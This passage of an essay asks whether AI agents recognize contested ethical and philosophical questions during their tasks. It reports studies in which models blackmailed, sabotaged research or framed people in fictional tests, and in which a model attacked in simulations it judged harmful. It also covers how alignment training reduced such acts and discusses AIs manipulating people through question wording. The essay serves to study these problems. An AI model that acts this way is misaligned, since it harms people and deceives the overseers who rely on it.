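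In HarvestBench, reasoning helped a great deal, but only when the briefing mentioned morality. With the morality briefing, switching off reasoning raised the share of animals driven over from 4.5% to 94.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.4% to 60.9% for GPT-5 mini. With the neutral briefing, it changed either model's share by at most eight points. Longer reasoning seems to have helped these models apply a consideration the prompt had already raised much more than it helped them raise a new one. If so, giving an agent more time to think won't by itself make it notice a hidden commitment.

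A model can notice a problem and still fail to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to say that a problem has no solution. Similarly, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often launched attacks even in simulations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

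Answers to a separate question still don't reveal what a model was considering while it worked. A person who agrees that they left the oven on may not have thought of it until someone asked. Looking inside the model is more informative, and it may become more necessary. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, the absence of an issue from their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence that they overlooked it.

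None of these experiments involves a dispute about decision theory or personal identity. Their ethical questions are also easier to spot than the question in the health agency's formula, since nearly everyone has heard that some people object to bullfights.

### Can developers train the habit?

One could reply that the models only lack a habit, which developers can train. They already recognize the issues when someone asks. If they only need to do the same during a task, training might fix these failures without making the models any better at philosophy.

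The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking seriously unethical actions in fictional tests. In these tests, an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases before they trained it on several kinds of material.

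The first attempt used about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, and reduced the rate only to 15%. Using responses in which the AI also explained its values and reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers achieved the same improvement with a smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This set had 3 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), compared with about 85 million for the set of temptations. The AI in these conversations never uses tools or faces a dilemma itself, yet training on them changed what the model did as an agent. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of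 how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the original failures that would apply to the travel agent. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so the model had little practice applying its values while acting. Adding tools to the training tasks helped, even though the model didn't need them to do what the user asked.

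However, the tests count harmful actions, so they don't show whether the training made models notice more ethical problems or act better on those they already noticed. Blackmail is also obviously wrong. A model that learns to refuse it may still replace beef with chicken in an order without comment, because the order doesn't look like a temptation to do wrong. And in the advice conversations, the user has already described the dilemma, so the model doesn't have to recognize it unprompted.

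Other evidence counts against easy transfer. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote seven months later that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a related method, training models on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. On realistic tests of conversations and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about good behaviour scored about the same as one trained on documents about bad behaviour.

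These findings are compatible with Anthropic's success on blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues used a similar kind of document to reduce blackmail from 65% to 19%, but with a different model and different texts, so the details of the training clearly matter. It is still unknown whether a habit of noticing would spread from one subject to another. A developer could test this by training a model to flag disputes about animals and medical care, then checking whether it flags the dispute about decision theory in the laboratory schedule. If it did, that would strongly support the view that noticing is a general habit. If it flagged only disputes about animals and medical care, developers would have to train models to notice each dispute separately.

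Developers may not have to rely on agents to notice ethical questions unprompted. They could prompt a second model to check whether each decision depends on something that informed people dispute. The reviewer would have no other task, so operating instructions wouldn't interfere with the check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent flags 20% of contested decisions unprompted and a reviewer flags 90%. Out of 1,000 contested decisions, the agent alone would miss 800 and the reviewer would miss 100.

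The reviewer would add work to every decision and would produce false alarms of its own. It would also depend on what the record contains. A ticket to a bullfight is easy to question because the receipt shows what it is for. The health agency's record might show only that one treatment gained more years than the other, so the developers would also have to give the reviewer the formula and the patients' ages.

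## Cases where recognizing the question is as hard as answering it

A reviewer with the right records could catch many hidden commitments that a busy agent misses. But the reviewer has to know what question to look for, whether it matters enough to raise, whether informed people still disagree about it, and how to pose it to a person. Each can require some of the same philosophical skill as answering the question.

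### Questions that nobody has formulated yet

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something they don't know at all. The puzzle, as Haslanger explains it in the philosophy course handout *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, is that people have no need to search for what they already know and can't search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. Even if they came across it, they couldn't tell that they had found it.

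A common reply to the puzzle of how to look for something unknown is that people often know enough to start looking. A doctor can look for the cause of a fever without knowing what it is, because the cause has to explain the symptoms. The search is easier still for a system that checks decisions against a list of disputes, because the list describes what to look for. The puzzle is more serious for disputes that no one has listed.

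The philosopher G. E. Moore thought finding the question was the main difficulty in philosophy. In the preface to *Principia Ethica* (1903), he blames most disagreement in ethics on people trying to answer a question before working out exactly what it is. They argue over "yes" or "no" when they have several questions in mind, some with the answer "yes" and others "no". In particular, he thinks they confuse what is good in itself with what people ought to do.

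The health agency's choice raises both of Moore's questions. One is whether 50 more years for one person is a better outcome than 40 years shared among five. The other is whether the agency ought to pick the better outcome or give every patient an equal chance. Someone could think the 50 years is the better outcome and still think the agency should draw lots.

If Moore is right, recognizing a philosophical question is harder than it looks and answering it is easier. He admits that distinguishing questions from one another is often very difficult, but expects that a determined attempt would often succeed and that many disagreements would then disappear. Yet many disagreements remain, including the one over Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have stated very precisely.

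Einstein and Infeld (1938) similarly claim in *The Evolution of Physics* that in science, formulating a problem is often "more essential than its solution", which may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Their example is the speed of light. Galileo proposed to measure it with two people signaling each other with lanterns. At a distance of a mile, they would have had to detect a delay of about a hundred-thousandth of a second, which was impossible at the time. Ole Rømer obtained a rough figure from astronomical observations in the 1670s, and Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed on Earth in 1849 using a mirror in place of the second person.

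This example also counts against them, because Galileo could state the problem long before anyone could solve it. Formulating a question may take more imagination than answering it but much less time.

The non-identity problem was hard to formulate. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a community that can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, life will be slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Most people would say that this harms those who live later. But the choice also affects whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would be a different child. After three centuries, Parfit argues, nobody alive in that community would have been born if it had conserved the resources. If their lives are worth living, using up the resources has not made any of them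 worse off, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with doing so.

People knew the relevant facts about reproduction long before they saw the non-identity problem, and Henry Sidgwick had compared populations of different sizes in the nineteenth century. Yet according to a review of the essay collection *Harming Future Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem was first mentioned by Thomas Schwartz in 1978 and Robert Adams in 1979. Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit then discussed it in more detail.

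Once the non-identity problem had a name, other philosophers had little trouble seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it as widely recognized by the 1980s. Many philosophers thought the obvious solution was to drop the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone and to compare the total wellbeing in each outcome. But comparing totals seems to favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The non-identity problem remains one of the hardest in population ethics, so even here answering the question has proved harder than formulating it. But a system with a complete list of the disputes known in 1977 would have missed the problem in every decision about energy or climate.

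Most decisions probably raise questions that philosophers have already named. The two scheduling agents use new technology, but philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A system could also search for new questions by looking for judgments that conflict with the reasons people give for them. For example, Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. People tell her that waiting would be better for her child, but if she waited, she would have a different child. A system that checked whether the stated reason was true might notice the problem without having heard of it.

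Questions that nobody has formulated would still cause errors that ordinary tests can't detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 950 of 1,000 contested decisions raise known questions and the other 50 raise unknown ones. If a system flags 90% of the first group and none of the second, it catches 855 decisions, a hit rate of 85.5%. Philosophers who tested it only on known disputes would report 90%. A researcher could get some idea of the size of this gap by training a model only on texts from before 1978 and testing whether it flags the question raised by Parfit's choice about resources.

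### When the stakes depend on the answer

Recognizing a question doesn't settle whether it is worth raising. Parfit imagines a health service that can afford only one of two programmes. One would test pregnant women for a treatable condition and so prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. The other would test women who plan to conceive and advise those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months until it has passed. Each year, 1,000 children without the disability would then be born instead of 1,000 different children with it.

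Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile. If he is right, the service can choose either. But if what is bad must be bad for someone, choosing the second programme fails 1,000 children a year whom the first would have helped, and makes no child better off. So failing to raise the question does either no harm or serious harm, depending on the answer.

Insects raise a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a farm's purchasing agent is choosing between two pesticides, and the cheaper one would kill a billion more insects, each of which would suffer for an hour. Let w be the weight of an insect's suffering relative to a person's. The extra harm equals 1,000,000,000w hours of human suffering. If w is one in a million, that is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If w is one in a hundred, it is 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years.

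If the agent's overseers want to hear only about decisions with at least 100,000 hours at stake, the agent should raise this one only if w is at least one in 10,000. Published weights fall on both sides of that threshold. The table applies several weights for black soldier flies to the billion insects. Rethink Priorities' weights are already adjusted for the chance that flies feel nothing. Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the ratio of a fly's neurons to a human's, and favours a compromise between that ratio and Rethink Priorities' median.

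| Basis for the weight | Weight of one fly (human = 1) | Harm from the cheaper pesticide, in human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Share of a human's neurons | 0.000004 | About 4,000 |
| Grilo's compromise | 0.00023 | 230,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.013 | 13 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile | 0.196 | 196 million |

The agent can avoid choosing a weight by using the highest credible estimate to judge the stakes. It would then raise the pesticide decision, because 196 million is far above the threshold. But this rule would also flag many other decisions. Rethink Priorities applied two of its nine models to much simpler organisms, and from those results Grilo calculated minimum weights of about 0.0033 for nematodes, which are tiny worms, and 0.0000385 for bacteria. A gram of soil can contain a billion bacteria, so those in a one-kilogram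 bag of compost would together count for as much as 38.5 million people. Harm to them from ten seconds of gardening would exceed the threshold.

Grilo thinks these weights are much too high and that the method is partly responsible. One model counts 37 behavioural traits equally. If an organism is sentient, however simple it is, a 12.5% chance of having just one of these traits therefore gives it a weight of at least 0.125/37, or about 0.003. Bob Fischer, who led the Rethink Priorities project, replied that the models are not meant for organisms whose probability of sentience is extremely low. Fischer has no precise cut-off for "extremely low" and says judgment calls are unavoidable.

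The rule therefore depends on someone's judgment of which weights are credible. Suppose the developers exclude any organism with less than a 1% chance of being sentient, the lowest figure Rethink Priorities thinks anyone could justify for the invertebrates it studied. Grilo assumes a chance of 0.46% for bacteria and 6.8% for nematodes, so this cut-off would exclude bacteria but not nematodes. If a lawn has a million nematodes per square metre, harming those under about 30 square metres for an hour would reach the threshold.

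Overseers could reduce referrals by choosing a weight for flies and a policy on nematodes, which the agent would then apply to every purchase. Until they do, the agent needs at least a rough idea of which weights are too extreme to take seriously. Ruling out extreme weights is much easier than finding the correct one, but it is still part of answering the question.

### When people disagree about whether a question is open

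People who disagree about a philosophical question may also disagree about whether it is still open. One moral example is whether a benefit matters less because it comes later. Many economists discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year, but the health agency's formula does not. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the 25-year-old's 50 years would count as about 23, and the five older patients' combined 40 years would count as about 34. The agency would then fund the older patients, as it would at any rate above about 1.1%.

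Parfit calls it indefensible to apply a discount rate to the moral importance of future events. At 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He accepts that later effects are often harder to predict, but thinks the difficulty doesn't track distance in time closely enough to justify a fixed rate. His examples concern future generations, and someone could treat the later years of a single life differently.

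Parfit considers the matter settled, but economists disagree with him and with one another. In the climate policy debate, Nicholas Stern discounted for the passage of time alone at 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus at 1.5%. The agency would fund the 25-year-old if it adopted Stern's rate and the older patients if it adopted Nordhaus's.

Personal identity is a metaphysical example. Suppose Parfit's mother had conceived a few seconds later, so that a child grew from the same egg but a different sperm. Parfit thinks there may be no answer to whether that child would have been him, and calls such questions empty. Similarly, once doctors know which memories and traits the patient with dementia still has, there may be nothing further to discover about whether she is the same person. If so, her carers should stop trying to find out and ask directly how much authority her directive has. Someone who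 believes in souls would say there is a further fact to discover, so whether the question is empty is part of the dispute about identity.

A survey seems to avoid this difficulty, because it can show that a question is contested regardless of who is right. This works well for discounting and personal identity. Both are contested, so a system should flag them however it evaluates Parfit's arguments.

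Surveying philosophers to recognize a philosophical question works less well when one side may simply be making a bad argument. Some people object to reparations for American slavery because the descendants of enslaved people would not exist without slavery, so it can't have made them worse off. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin sees "no genuine philosophical problems here", because the objection relies on a caricature of harm. A survey would probably find that philosophers disagree about whether she is right. A system that followed the survey would raise the objection with officials deciding on reparations, and if Shiffrin is right, it would give them a bad reason to refuse.

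The survey could instead ask whether informed people can reasonably disagree, but respondents may disagree about that too. The results also depend on who is surveyed. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai points out that people disagree a great deal within one philosophical tradition and even more across the world. A worldwide survey might therefore make nearly every question look open, while a survey of one profession could miss objections worth considering.

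A test based only on the question itself would avoid these problems, but philosophers don't agree on one. Moore argued that "it is pleasant, but is it good?" remains an open question, much as Floridi's Alice could keep asking why they were having a party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore's argument still supports some theories of ethics, but some philosophers dismiss it as crudely fallacious.

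### When asking influences the answer

Even a question that deserves attention can mislead the people who hear it. Parfit imagines officials who choose an energy policy safe for centuries but later causing a disaster that kills thousands of people. If the victims' lives are worth living and they would not have been born under a safer policy, the choice is not worse for them. Parfit suggests that, if philosophers can't find a better theory, it may be best to conceal this point from the officials, because they may be more likely to decide correctly if they falsely believe that the risky policy would be worse for its victims.

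An AI system that concealed the point would already have taken a view on what the officials should decide, but raising it would give them a reason to worry less about the victims. The system could add that Parfit and many others remained just as concerned about future generations after seeing the problem, but that would also influence the officials.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that 72% of people preferred a programme that would save 200 people out of 600 to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. An assistant that knew this could get either answer from the health agency's board by choosing the wording.

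Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to have much more power to influence people than teachers or advertisers have, because they will be far better at predicting and controlling how people respond. They will therefore need to know what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric does. A system may be unable to find out by asking people, because it may foresee that their answers will depend on how it presents the question.

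Suppose an assistant wants to know whether it may appeal to a smoker's fear for their children to help them quit. It predicts that the smoker will agree if it asks about "support that works" and refuse if it asks about "using your fear". The assistant has recognized the question, but to ask it fairly, it must know which wording respects the smoker's judgment, and that requires a view about manipulation.

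The assistant could show the smoker both wordings and its predictions, or let someone else write the question. Either would help, especially while systems predict people only roughly. A system that predicted people very well could also foresee how the smoker would react to the disclosure, or what a particular writer would ask. People could instead agree beforehand on rules for how AI systems ask them questions. The rules would take a position on manipulation, but people would choose it openly. The rules would still miss some cases nobody had foreseen.

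Carlsmith also describes cases that a system can't put to people at all. There may be too little time, or the case may be too complicated to explain, as with an interaction with a million bots through a data structure that no human could follow. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the difficulty by imagining that ants had aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans would have options the ants could never have thought of, and Conitzer finds no fully satisfactory way for the humans to serve the ants.

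A cautious system could refuse to act when it can't explain a case, but in an emergency refusing may do more harm than acting. If it gave people a simplified summary instead, it would have to decide which features of the case mattered morally.

Carlsmith thinks people could survive many of an AI's philosophical mistakes, partly because doubtful cases often matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make it doubtful also make it less important. Another reason is that the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, is usually easy to classify without subtle philosophy. A system is also less likely to reach strange cases if it aims to be honest enough rather than as honest as possible. Finally, people need to take the next few steps well, but they don't need to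 settle every philosophical question now. These are good reasons to doubt that every missed question would be a catastrophe, but doubtful cases can still matter a great deal when there are a billion of them, as with the insects.

Carlsmith proposes that developers start by building AIs that don't turn against people and that help with work that requires only a rough grasp of human concepts. These AIs could then help people prepare for harder questions. For example, they could help build AIs that reason about philosophy more like humans do, or help develop whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). They could also look for ways to rely more on ordinary human judgment.

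Some questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, might wait until then. Carlsmith worries that the question of manipulation can't, because the AIs that help with this work will probably be able to manipulate the people they work with.

### What better recognition would fix

Better recognition would help most when a system overlooks a question that philosophers have already named, such as the dispute about years and lives that the agency's formula leaves out. It would also help a system find questions that nobody has formulated, although this is close to doing original philosophy. Schwartz and Adams had to notice a consequence of ordinary beliefs about future people that almost everyone had missed, though they did not have to solve the problem it raised.

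If the pesticide agent considered nematodes and bacteria as well as insects, it would flag far more decisions, so it would also need some ability to judge which weights are credible. A system that advises on reparations needs to judge whether an objection is good enough to raise, unless its developers want it to report every objection that has supporters. If a system can predict the answer that each wording of a question will produce, it needs at least a working rule about manipulation before it can ask people what they think.

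These tasks require only part of an answer, and people could supply some of it in advance by setting limits on the weights or agreeing on rules for asking questions. The system would still have to apply those limits and rules to cases those people had not imagined.

Dai worries that AIs could surpass humans in most fields while remaining worse at philosophy, and that it might then be too late for people to stop AI development. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Dai describes one narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand what this implies. Dai expects AIs to lack this ability by default, but thinks this may be somewhat easier to fix than their incompetence at philosophy.
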